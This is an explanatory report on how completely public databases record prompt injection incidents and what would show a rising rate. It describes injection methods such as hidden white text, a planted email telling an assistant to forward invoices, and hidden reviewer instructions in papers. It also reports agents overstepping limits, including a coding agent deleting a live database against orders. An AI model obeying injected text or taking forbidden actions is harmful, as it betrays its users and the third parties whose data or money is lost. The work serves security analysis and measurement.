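# Public reporting of prompt injection incidents: how complete the record is and what would show a rising rate

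## What a prompt injection failure is and when it becomes an incident

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the software's operator or user. The damage depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that can only reply with text may reveal its hidden configuration. An AI agent, a program in which the model chooses actions such as sending mail or running code and carries them out through tools, may send somebody's files to a stranger.

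Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection attacks work. Cases in which a real person or company was harmed are much harder to find, and people disagree about whether the harm is rare or just unseen. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, describes an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in operation. Any argument about that gap depends on what is counted, and people who count "injections" are counting several different things.

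### One stream of text

A product of this kind assembles the model's input from several sources. The operator, the company that runs the product, supplies standing instructions called the system prompt, which users normally do not see. The user types a request, and the software may add outside content such as a web page, a PDF or an email. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each source begins and ends, but the labels are also text, and only training makes the model tend to follow them.

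Models therefore cannot reliably tell trusted instructions in the system prompt from untrusted ones in a user's input (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). They can sometimes do so, partly because developers have trained them to give privileged instructions priority and have marked outside content so that models can recognise it. Deep and colleagues tested nine defence set-ups that guarded secrets in a system prompt against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before it was sent, did not. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which has a product for verifying such defences, so they have an interest in this result. But *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026),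 a solicitor's account, reports that providers of legal AI tools, who have the opposite interest, also accept that no system can certify a document free of injection, even though they treat uploaded documents as untrusted reference data.

In direct injection, the attacker types a message into a company's chatbot that leads the model to set aside the company's instructions, for example by disclosing the system prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker doesn't use the product, but puts the text into a web page, email or document that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, who may only have asked for a summary. The text can be hidden from human readers. Smith mentions white lettering on a white page, minute fonts and document metadata.

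People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get round a model's rules for their own benefit, typically to obtain material that its maker trained it to refuse. A jailbreak does not make anyone's assistant act against them. Jailbreaks and direct injections can be worded much alike, and the border between them is not sharp, because both go against what the operator wants. But a jailbreak targets the model's own rules, while an injection targets the authority that an application gives to its operator or user. A count of injections that included jailbreaks would largely measure how people play with chatbots.

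### Five stages of one attack

Suppose the office manager of a small building firm has an AI assistant that reads her inbox each morning and writes a summary. It can also search old mail and send messages for her. A stranger emails the firm an ordinary-looking enquiry about a kitchen extension. The stranger also includes text that the manager will not see, instructing any AI system to forward the firm's recent invoices to an outside address.

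Once the attacker has planted the text, the assistant may never read it, because the spam filter may discard the message or the manager may have switched the assistant off for the week. If the assistant does read the text while preparing the summary, the model may ignore the passage, mention it in the summary as an oddity, or obey it and forward the invoices. Only obeying it counts as a prompt injection failure. That failure may still cause no harm, since the firm's mail server might stop the outgoing message or the attacker might have abandoned the address. If the invoices do arrive, the attacker can write to the firm's customers and ask them to pay into a different bank account. A public report follows only if the firm discovers the fraud, connects it with the assistant and tells someone who publicizes it.

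The figures below are invented. They cover every firm that uses this assistant, over two successive years.

| Stage | Year 1 | Year 2 | Question that the count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted | 10,000 | 40,000 | How often do attackers try? |
| Text read | 4,000 | 16,000 | How often does an attempt reach a model? |
| Text obeyed | 40 | 40 | How often does a deployed system fail? |
| Harm done | 10 | 10 | How often does a failure hurt someone? |
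| Harm reported | 1 | 4 | How many cases can the public see? |

The number of firms harmed was the same in both years. Yet a company that scans mail for planted text would announce that attacks had quadrupled, and a newspaper reader would see a rise from one case to four. The assistant's vendor could truthfully claim a large improvement, because the model obeyed 1% of the planted texts it read in the first year and 0.25% in the second.

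Real attempts also stop at different stages. Smith describes lawyers in Brazil who put a command meant for a court's AI system into a petition. The command reached the system, which flagged and blocked it. Smith also describes a litigant in Connecticut who hid text in court filings. That court used no AI to review the filings, so the text was planted but never reached any model of the court's.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and vulnerabilities

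Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew the line at harm. They wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system also underlies the European Union's AI Act. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm of one of these kinds:

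- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a shorter explanation for the public, describes incidents as actual harm and hazards as potential harm.

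Under the clarifications, financial loss counts as harm to property. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so a prompt injection attack can still meet the definition. Near misses, which could have led to an incident but did not, count as hazards.

The building firm has had a near miss if its mail server stops the forwarded invoices, and an incident if customers pay the wrong account. The classification is less clear if the attacker receives the invoices but never uses them. Nobody has lost money, but customers' names and addresses have left the firm, and if that breaches data protection law, the event arguably qualifies as an incident under the heading of rights. Two careful people could therefore apply the same definition and record this case differently.

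A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. The public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known software weakness a number. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has one. Smith describes it as a flaw that let a single email make the assistant leak sensitive data without a click from the user. A CVE record does not show how many people were affected, so one record may correspond to no victims or to thousands. Some weaknesses also don't suit a numbered list, because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, an agent's components can each work as designed while the weakness arises from the way they interact.

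Some record-keepers include events that the OECD would not count as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, lists the Brazilian petition as incident 1497. Its title for the entry, reproduced in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), describes an injection that "reportedly tried" to manipulate the court's system, which is a hazard at most by the OECD's wording. There is a good case for collecting such events, because an organisation can learn from a near miss without anyone being harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven choices a system's designer has to make. Adding up records from systems that chose differently is a problem because those systems count different kinds of events.

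### Two kinds of report

People who agree on what happened may still want different facts about it. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety reporting, which covers harm that an AI system does to people outside it, from security reporting, which covers harm that outsiders do to the system. A safety report usually starts with a failure of the model, such as a biased output or an invented fact, and the person it harmed. A security report assumes that an attacker exploited a weakness and harmed the operator, so it needs more information about the attacker and how they got in.

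Prompt injection is both a security problem and a safety problem. A stranger attacks the building firm's assistant, and the assistant's actions then harm customers who had no part in running it. A consumer regulator would ask how many customers lost money and how much. A security team would ask for the original email with its hidden passage, the assistant's permissions, the log of each tool it used and the source of the text that triggered the forwarding. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports on agents to include the evidence a security team would ask for, and they warn that manipulated input may exist only briefly and be gone after the event. A safety report could therefore list every leaked invoice and lost payment, and be complete by its own standard, but omit the evidence needed to establish later that injection was the cause.

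The law can widen the gap between prompt injection failures and reported incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromise triggers this duty only if it leads to harm. If an attacker took control of an assistant without causing any harm that the Act recognises, the provider would not have to report it under that article.

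### The Meta support bot

Even a case with thousands of victims can be hard to classify. According to *When the Help Desk Becomes the Attack Surface* (2026), a column by the vendor Arthur, in March 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, promoted an AI support assistant that could act on users' requests, including password resets. Hackers asked it to link other people's accounts to email addresses the hackers controlled. An early report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, connected their claims with takeovers of the Obama White House and Sephora accounts. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected.

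Most descriptions of the Instagram account hacks make them sound like prompt injection. In *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Whittaker (2026) wrote that hackers "tricked" Meta's chatbot, though he added that they did it simply by asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* (2026) describes hackers "allegedly convincing it". But in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska, Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug in a separate code path, the system did not check that the email address a requester supplied matched the one on the account. An attacker could then reset the password and log in, unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication. The software developer Willison (2026) thought that the case "hardly even qualifies" as an injection and blamed the decision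 to give a support bot that much power.

It could be counted under a broad reading of the definition, because an outsider typed a request, the system acted on it, and Meta did not want strangers to receive reset links.

However, the request did not override any instruction that Meta is known to have given the bot. Sending reset links was its job. If the code had included the missing check, the request would have failed even if the model had accepted it. The attack would also have worked on a plain web form that lacked the same check. Meta promised to fix the authentication check before any relaunch and mentioned no change to the model, which is consistent with the fault lying in the check rather than the model.

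Meta has an obvious interest in blaming a code path rather than its AI, and it did not say in the letter whether the bot had instructions to confirm who owned an account, the one fact that would nearly settle the matter. If the bot had such instructions and the hackers' wording led it to disregard them, this was a direct injection. If it had none, the bot held authority that nobody checked. The published facts better support the second description, and a careful count of injection incidents would list the case separately and explain why.

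The hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI chatbot was an incident on either description. In a machine-written label, the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) classes it as one and attributes the harm to a "malfunction in its security logic", which leaves the cause open. Atherton places it in a broad group of 11 cases of agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. A researcher who searched the public record for chatbots that somebody "tricked" would probably include it, but one who relied on Meta's letter probably would not. So few harmful cases are on record that including or excluding this one can visibly change the total, and the choice affects a count of victims far more than a count of cases.

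The number of victims is uncertain. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, citing the New York Times, reports that about 34,000 users were affected and that roughly 20,000 of them had their accounts compromised. Meta told Nebraska that its figure of 37 for that state was an upper bound, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. The recorded dates also differ. The AI Incident Database gives an approximate date of 31 May 2026, the day Meta discovered the problem. The Maine record dates the breach from 17 April, more than six weeks earlier.

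## How incident databases and public reports are compiled

The two dates for the Instagram hacks come from two kinds of record. Maine's list contains what companies report to the state after a data breach. The AI Incident Database (AIID) contains what volunteers and editors find in public sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to date an ongoing episode from the earliest documented harm. For the Instagram hacks that would be 17 April, but somebody has to notice the Maine filing and change the AIID entry.

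Most of the records people cite on prompt injection rely on reports that someone else published first. The records differ in who selects the reports, who checks them and what one entry represents. Those choices determine whether an injection is recorded as an incident, as a weakness or not at all.

### Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Most reports are news articles, but some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. An editor then attaches the report to an existing incident or opens a new one. Later articles, lawsuits and regulators' letters about the same event go into the same entry, so more coverage of an event should not raise the number of incidents recorded.

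*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate trends in AI harm from public data and examines who supplies the database. At the time, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, an average of about 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the rest. Most contributors come across an article and submit it, though some run keyword alerts or searches. Coverage of a class of attack can therefore depend on whether a hundred or so people happen to read the security press.

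Editors check whether the source describes a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, they ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not investigate the events themselves. Atherton and McGregor describe the entries as publicly documented allegations, which is why so many of their titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

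An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, and a built-in safeguard that works usually does not qualify. If the building firm's assistant reads the hidden passage and flags it in the morning summary, an editor would normally leave the event out. If the assistant forwards the invoices and an unrelated rule on the mail server happens to stop the message, an editor could include it. Atherton and McGregor also warn against treating every blocked probe as a near miss, and they presume that a proof-of-concept attack without a real victim is not an incident. The database can still hold such reports as "issues", its word for hazards and weaknesses that have not yet led to a qualifying event.

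The Brazilian court petition, which the court's own system blocked, is a borderline entry by that standard. Editors added it before the current version of the guide came out, and the guide's rules are defaults that they can depart from.

The number of entries also doesn't measure the number of victims. The Instagram entry covers more than 20,000 people, and incident 1585 covers over 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Editors may keep one entry for a campaign and another for an event within it, so the same victim can appear twice. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Two of the 12, both broad accounts not centred on an individual case, accounted for nearly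 all of that range.

The results of a search for prompt injection also depend on how editors have worded and tagged the database's entries. Of 148 titles added between May and July 2026, only one contains the words "prompt injection". A title search for that phrase would miss another of these entries, in which someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The October 2026 guide expanded the tag vocabulary for AI agents and other systems, but editors who revise an old entry do not have to research which systems were involved. An increase in entries tagged as agent cases could therefore come partly from the change in tagging.

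In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues distinguish missing information that outsiders cannot get from information that no longer exists. An operator may not have logged enough of the model's inputs and outputs, or someone may have destroyed the logs. They conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. For prompt injection incidents, the lost information may include the injected text itself.

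### A batch of 148 entries

AIID added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 between May and July. Much of the final increase, which was more than a third, came from decisions about what to research.

Atherton, who edits the database, began reading the local press in Kosovo more closely after reports of manipulated media around an election there, and then worked backwards through older coverage. Judging by their titles, 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, for events from August 2025 to May 2026. Fourteen of these are among the roundup's 25 political influence operations, so one editor's search produced more than half of that group. These entries therefore don't show that fake videos suddenly increased in Kosovo, or that political manipulation surged in general.

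Subtracting the Kosovo entries leaves 133, still well above 109. But the previous batch also included deliberate searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news, so removing such entries from only one batch doesn't make the two comparable. Both batches also contain old events, and the May to July batch includes entries dated to January 2020.

The cut-off date had the opposite effect. Several developments involving AI agents happened, or attracted more coverage, near the end of July, and editors processed them too late for this roundup, so Atherton held them over for the next one. His group "agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse" has 11 entries. In the February to April roundup, he had listed seven failures of agents and other operational software and, separately, five cases of cybersecurity and malicious use. Comparing the earlier total of 12 with the later 11 doesn't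 establish whether anything changed, because the groups had different boundaries and the later roundup was missing the latest cases.

Atherton himself warns that the groups are "editorial groupings" and not measures of how often particular harms occurred. The warning applies even more strongly to prompt injection, which has no group of its own.

### News that a machine sorts

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is far larger. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as AIID. Nobody submits them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process runs daily and works as follows:

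1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, gathers more than 150,000 articles a day, clusters those about the same happening into an "event" and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, using a summary of each event.
3. The models then label every article in the event from its full text. If the articles differ, the event takes the most common label among them.
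4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, working from three articles by different outlets that rank highly in their countries.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It gives two figures for daily output, around 10 incidents or hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another. In November 2024 it replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been relabelling earlier entries with language models too, but until that work is finished, any difference between counts from before and after the change may partly reflect the new method.

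The monitor can also count one incident more than once, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. A data breach typically produces a first report, then a company statement, then a lawsuit months afterwards. AIID would treat all of these as one incident.

Mengesha and colleagues measured how much this can matter, again with self-harm and chatbots. Their search of the OECD monitor, limited to the United States, returned eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw matches therefore showed a nearly tenfold rise, while the individual cases rose threefold. Prompt injection may not produce duplicates at the same rate, since chatbot suicides have attracted long-running lawsuits and intense coverage,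 but the number of raw matches in the monitor is still not a reliable count of cases.

### One report on its way through the monitor

The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry from April 2026, describes vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, two platforms for AI agents. Capsule Security discovered that attackers could use public forms to extract sensitive corporate data, and Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches. Despite the headline, the summary mentions no actual attacker and no company whose data was stolen.

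The monitor nevertheless labelled the event an incident rather than a hazard. According to the machine-written explanation, the flaws were "exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and data left the systems, which harmed property and organisations' security.

The model most likely misclassified a demonstration as a crime. Researchers who find a flaw normally exploit it on their own account or a test copy to show that it is real, and data does leave the system when they do. A journalist can accurately report that they "exploited" the flaw and "exfiltrated" the data, but the same words would describe a theft. A model given only the article cannot check whose data it was. The entry shows no sign of a real victim, though it does not rule one out. Without a victim, this would be a hazard under the OECD's own definitions.

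Choosing the label by a vote across articles helps when one journalist has written carelessly, but not when several outlets have repeated the same announcement, since they will have repeated its verbs too. In this case the explanation refers to only one article.

The wrong label can lead to further errors. A researcher who filtered the OECD monitor for incidents would count the report as harm that had occurred, whereas AIID's editors would by default treat it as an issue, and a vendor would treat it as a vulnerability to patch. Anyone who wrote that "the OECD found" that injection had caused data leaks at two large companies would be wrong about the finding. They would also be wrong to attribute it to the OECD, because the monitor's pages carry a notice that their contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

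### Labels added to AIID's entries

MIT publishes an AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by attributes such as cause, type of risk and severity. The tracker makes the reports easier to search and chart but adds no cases, so an article that cites both AIID and MIT for the same pattern is citing one set of reports twice. MIT cautions that reporting is voluntary, that some sampling bias is inevitable and that readers should treat trends as indicative.

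MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested how consistently incidents can be labeled. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, and the team scored their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 on the severity of harm. Eight language models then classified the same incidents. On the AI Act labels, four of the eight agreed with the humans' eventual consensus less often than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the two humans' agreement with each other on all five sets of labels.

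That is encouraging, but the team tuned the instructions on the same 10 incidents it used for the final scores. It plans a larger study with some cases held back for scoring. Matching human agreement is also an easy standard to meet for severity, because the humans agreed only weakly with each other.

The more basic problem for injection is that the model had to choose a single category from each set. If a stranger manipulates a bot into sending money, the incident involves both a malicious actor and a system failure, and MIT has a top-level category for each. Similar injections could easily end up in different columns of the chart.

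### Records of weaknesses and techniques

Paeth and colleagues note that the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository indexes much the same kind of public report as AIID, but by different methods. AIAAIC also includes controversies, which don't have to involve harm, so its totals are not interchangeable with AIID's.

The CVE list comes from an older practice in which security researchers record flaws so that others can fix them. Software companies that take part in the programme can assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, and they also write the advisories that tell customers what to update. The organisation that knows most about a flaw is therefore often the one with the most to lose from describing it frankly. An increase in CVE records for prompt injection might mean that products have more flaws, that more researchers are looking for them,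 or that companies have become more willing to assign numbers to this kind of flaw.

MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that runs the CVE programme, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS case studies include both researchers' exercises and real attacks. An entry is good evidence that a technique works, but readers have to open it to find out whether there was a victim. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme circulates anonymised accounts among participating organisations. A company might tell such a group about an injection that it would never announce, but accounts shared only among participants do not add to the public record.

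Security companies also keep lists. These are valuable because a company that filters its customers' email or web traffic can see injection attempts that journalists will never hear about. But the company also decides what counts as an attack, and a high count helps it sell the filter. Unless the company publishes its method, an outsider can't tell how many items on its list are planted texts that no model obeyed, how many are laboratory demonstrations and how many involved loss.

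### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass in turn to reach a public database. They give no pass rates, so the example below uses invented ones, starting from 10,000 injections that did harm.

| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is of a kind that someone can detect | 0.3 | 3,000 |
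| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 0.8 | 1,200 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.2 | 240 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 120 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 0.8 | 96 |

The six rates multiply to 0.0096, so about 1 case in 100 reaches the database. Four of the six filters let through at least half of the cases that reach them, and none is extremely strict.

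Because the rates multiply, a change in any one of them changes the final count by the same proportion. If new reporting laws or more generous bug bounty rules raised disclosure from 0.2 to 0.4, the database would hold 192 cases, even though the number of injections had not changed. Errors in the guessed rates also multiply. If every true rate were half the one in the table, the database would hold one or two cases out of 10,000. Estimates of the hidden total made by dividing the recorded cases by a guessed pass rate are therefore likely to vary by large factors.

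An average rate can also mislead, because cases that pass one filter easily tend to pass the others easily. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 injections are spectacular and half of those reach the database, but only 1 in 200 of the other 9,900 does. The database again holds about 100 cases, but half of them come from 1% of the events. A researcher who used those entries to learn what a typical injection looks like would get a badly distorted answer.

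AIID's editors and the OECD's software control only capture and scope, the last two rows of the table. More searching, better language models and clearer definitions can improve both, but they can't recover a case that no victim noticed or that a company didn't disclose.

The filters describe how real cases go missing, but not how a database can list something that was never an incident, as probably happened with Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Mengesha and colleagues think that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible for deepfake scams, which have many known victims, but less safe for prompt injection, which has many demonstrations and few confirmed victims. A count is a lower bound only if the missing cases outnumber those included by mistake, and whether many injection victims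 are missing is still in dispute. A count of injection incidents can therefore serve as a minimum only after someone has checked the entries and removed the demonstrations.

The team is more cautious about data on deliberate harm in general, because attackers do not disclose what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. When the team tried its method on cyberattacks, the data were too poor to support any classification.

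### Which cases get through

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to reach a database are sudden, dramatic, new and unmistakably due to AI. Harms are also more likely to be recorded if the victims are individual consumers who have money, speak English and are willing to complain in public. The Instagram takeovers fit this description almost perfectly, since they involved a famous company, a chatbot that anyone could understand and the Obama White House's account. The building firm's case has few of these features. Its customers would have paid a false invoice, which has happened to many people without AI being involved, and the firm might never connect the loss with a summary that its assistant wrote.

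The record is biased by language, but probably no more for injection than for other AI harms. This bias is also the easiest to correct. The Kosovo stories were already in the local press, and the database lacked them only because nobody had submitted them. A similar search of security news in Portuguese or Japanese might well turn up a similar cluster of injection cases.

Whether an incident gets reported depends more on how dramatic it is than on how much damage it does. Most of what an injected agent can do is undramatic, such as copying a file, forwarding a message or changing a setting. An attack that drains a cryptocurrency account using Morse code makes a better story than one that quietly sends a supplier's price list to a competitor, even if the second costs the victim more.

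The effect of novelty is harder to predict because it changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage has grown for some, declined for others and been intermittent for the rest. The OECD (2025) also observed that incidents were getting more media attention but made up a smaller share of all AI news. An injection that succeeds against a well-known product is still news in 2026. Once such attacks are routine, journalists may stop writing about them, and the record could level off while the harm keeps growing. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a stable bias cancels out between one period and the next. This is sound for stable biases, but the bias toward novelty fades as an attack becomes familiar, so it can distort trends too.

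Bias towards victims who speak up probably distorts the record of prompt injection most. Someone whose face appears in a fraudulent advertisement can see it and complain. A firm whose assistant leaked its files may prefer not to report it, and the customers named in those files may never find out. A researcher who discovers the same flaw has good reason to publicise it, for example in a video or conference talk.

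## What the public record shows about injection

Researchers' demonstrations account for nearly all the prompt injections in ROGUE-AI, a catalogue of AI agent failures that a team at Texas A&M University compiled. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to re-create reported failures offline and test whether the reported cause produced the harm, and they succeeded in 89% of 108 attempts. They first had to check the reports and separate real harm from demonstrations, and that work gives an unusually clear picture of how injection appears in public reports.

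### From web searches to 199 incidents

Wang and colleagues count an event as an agent incident if an agent built on a language model used a tool to take an action that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. Their definition is wider than the OECD's, because an attack that researchers demonstrate on a product already on the market can qualify even if it hurts no one. Attacks on research prototypes do not qualify. The study includes only events that were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

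AI agents searched in six rounds. In the first, eight agents worked from written briefs, one for each area in which people use agents. The other five ran fixed queries and logged the results, so another team could repeat them. Screening and removing duplicates left 253 incidents.

Another agent then checked the incidents against the most detailed source it could open beyond the news coverage, such as a company's own account, a security advisory or a researcher's disclosure. It confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two came from a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Nearly a third of the records were therefore wrong,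 in some detail or altogether, before this check. Databases that accept press reports without checking them probably contain similar errors.

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for re-creation. An incident was eligible if it resulted from an action the agent chose and could be reproduced without training a model. The team excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. Only 29 of the 199 rely on news reports alone.

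Two models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled each incident by setting, root cause, adversary and type of harm. They also recorded whether an agent's decision caused the harm and whether reproducing it would require training. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 on the agent's decision to 0.88 on the adversary, on the scale that MIT's pilot used, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed on at least one label in 134 incidents, and a third model, GPT-5.6-luna, settled most of those disagreements. One of the researchers then read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final adversary and root cause every time. That is reassuring, but 30 agreements in a row are still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

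### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

The most common root cause, accounting for 82 of the 199 incidents, was what the team calls an untrusted instruction, the cause behind prompt injection. The table's third row is the totals minus the first two rows.

| How the incident is known | Incidents | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Attack demonstrated on a product | 89 | 88 | 76 |
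| Threat report or vendor evaluation | 38 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 199 | 109 | 82 |

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a typical demonstration. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed disguised code to an account connected to Manus, an AI agent. Manus ran the code while trying to decode the message and warned the account's owner only afterwards. The attack was the researchers' own test, and the flaw has since been fixed.

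In 62 of the 72 real-world incidents, by contrast, there was no attacker, and an agent doing its assigned task missed an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database while under orders to change nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute 23 of the 72 incidents to an agent acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient, and 21 to an agent taking a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to approve.

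Injection accounts for 76 of 89 demonstrations and 2 of 72 cases of real harm, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. Almost every demonstration has an attacker, because the researcher plays that role, while only 10 of the 72 harm cases had one. Among incidents with an attacker, injection accounts for 76 of 88 demonstrations and 2 of 10 cases of real harm. The gap is still wide, but the harm figure is based on only ten cases.

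The labels for the harmful incidents are also less certain than the 30 agreements suggest. When GPT-5.6-luna labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, but on the root cause in only 55. This was not a fully independent check, because the model had also helped to settle the original labels. Only two incidents were counted as injections, so with 17 disagreements about the cause, the true number could easily be zero or five. It is unlikely to be very large. Even if all ten incidents with an attacker and all six where the attacker's presence was disputed were injections, the total would be at most 16 of 72, or 22%, compared with 85% of the demonstrations.

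Mislabelling therefore can't explain the contrast, but selection might. Injection disclosed data in 44 of the 76 demonstrations and made unauthorised changes to systems in 27. In the wild, the most common harm was lost data, with 32 incidents, compared with 10 for disclosure. A database's owner finds out quickly if it is deleted but may not if it is copied, so the harm that researchers most often demonstrate with injection is also easy to miss.

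The 28 vendor evaluations, in which AI companies reported how agents behaved in their own tests, add little about injection. The team found no untrusted instructions among the incidents in such test environments, where most of the agents had gone beyond the scope of their task. The four remaining injections therefore almost certainly belong to the ten attack campaigns described in threat reports. These injections are important despite their small number because they involve real attackers targeting agents. A threat report can establish that an attack happened without identifying a victim, and the team keeps the campaigns separate from harm in the wild. Including the campaigns, the catalogue holds about six injections by real attackers over 22 months.

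### What the inclusion rules leave out

An injection that changes only what a model writes falls outside the catalogue, because no agent used a tool. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists several such cases alongside others that did involve tools. Researchers at 14 universities were found in 2025 to have put hidden instructions in their own papers telling any AI reviewer to be positive. A model that obeyed would only have written a kinder review, though that review might have kept another researcher out of a conference. Hidden text that made the building firm's assistant leave a customer's complaint out of the morning summary would not qualify either.

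The number of injections also depends on the choice to give each incident only one root cause. A separate label, "untrusted component", covers 21 incidents in which a tool, software package or rules file was malicious or changed after the user had approved it. Some malicious tools work through a description that the model reads and follows, which is indirect prompt injection under a broad definition. Reclassifying such cases would raise the number of injections, but no more than ten could be harmful, because the team labelled only ten of the harmful incidents as having an attacker.

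Excluding malicious owners has a larger effect on the finding that most harm had no attacker. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled a second catalogue, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in the subject. Human curators decided the labels, and each record must quote a source that establishes the event or the weakness.

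Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* counts an event as realized harm only if a real party suffered real consequences. It excludes a researcher's proof that an attack could work, even if the proof was carried out against a live system. Of the 285 records from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, only five involved realized harm. In one of those five, an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

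Demonstrations rarely come with victims in either catalogue, but the two differ on how often harm involves an attacker. When Kumar and colleagues restrict the registry to generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, 81 records involve real harm. Of these, 34 came to light as failures without an adversary and 44, more than half, as attacks in the wild. In ROGUE-AI, attacks account for 10 of 72 harmful records. The registry covers more years and has a category for misuse, which may include cases that Wang and colleagues exclude because the agent's owner was malicious. Its attacks also include malicious components and ordinary software flaws, so 44 is not a count of injections and can't confirm or refute the count of two. The comparison does show that the finding that most harm from agents has no attacker depends partly on the inclusion rules.

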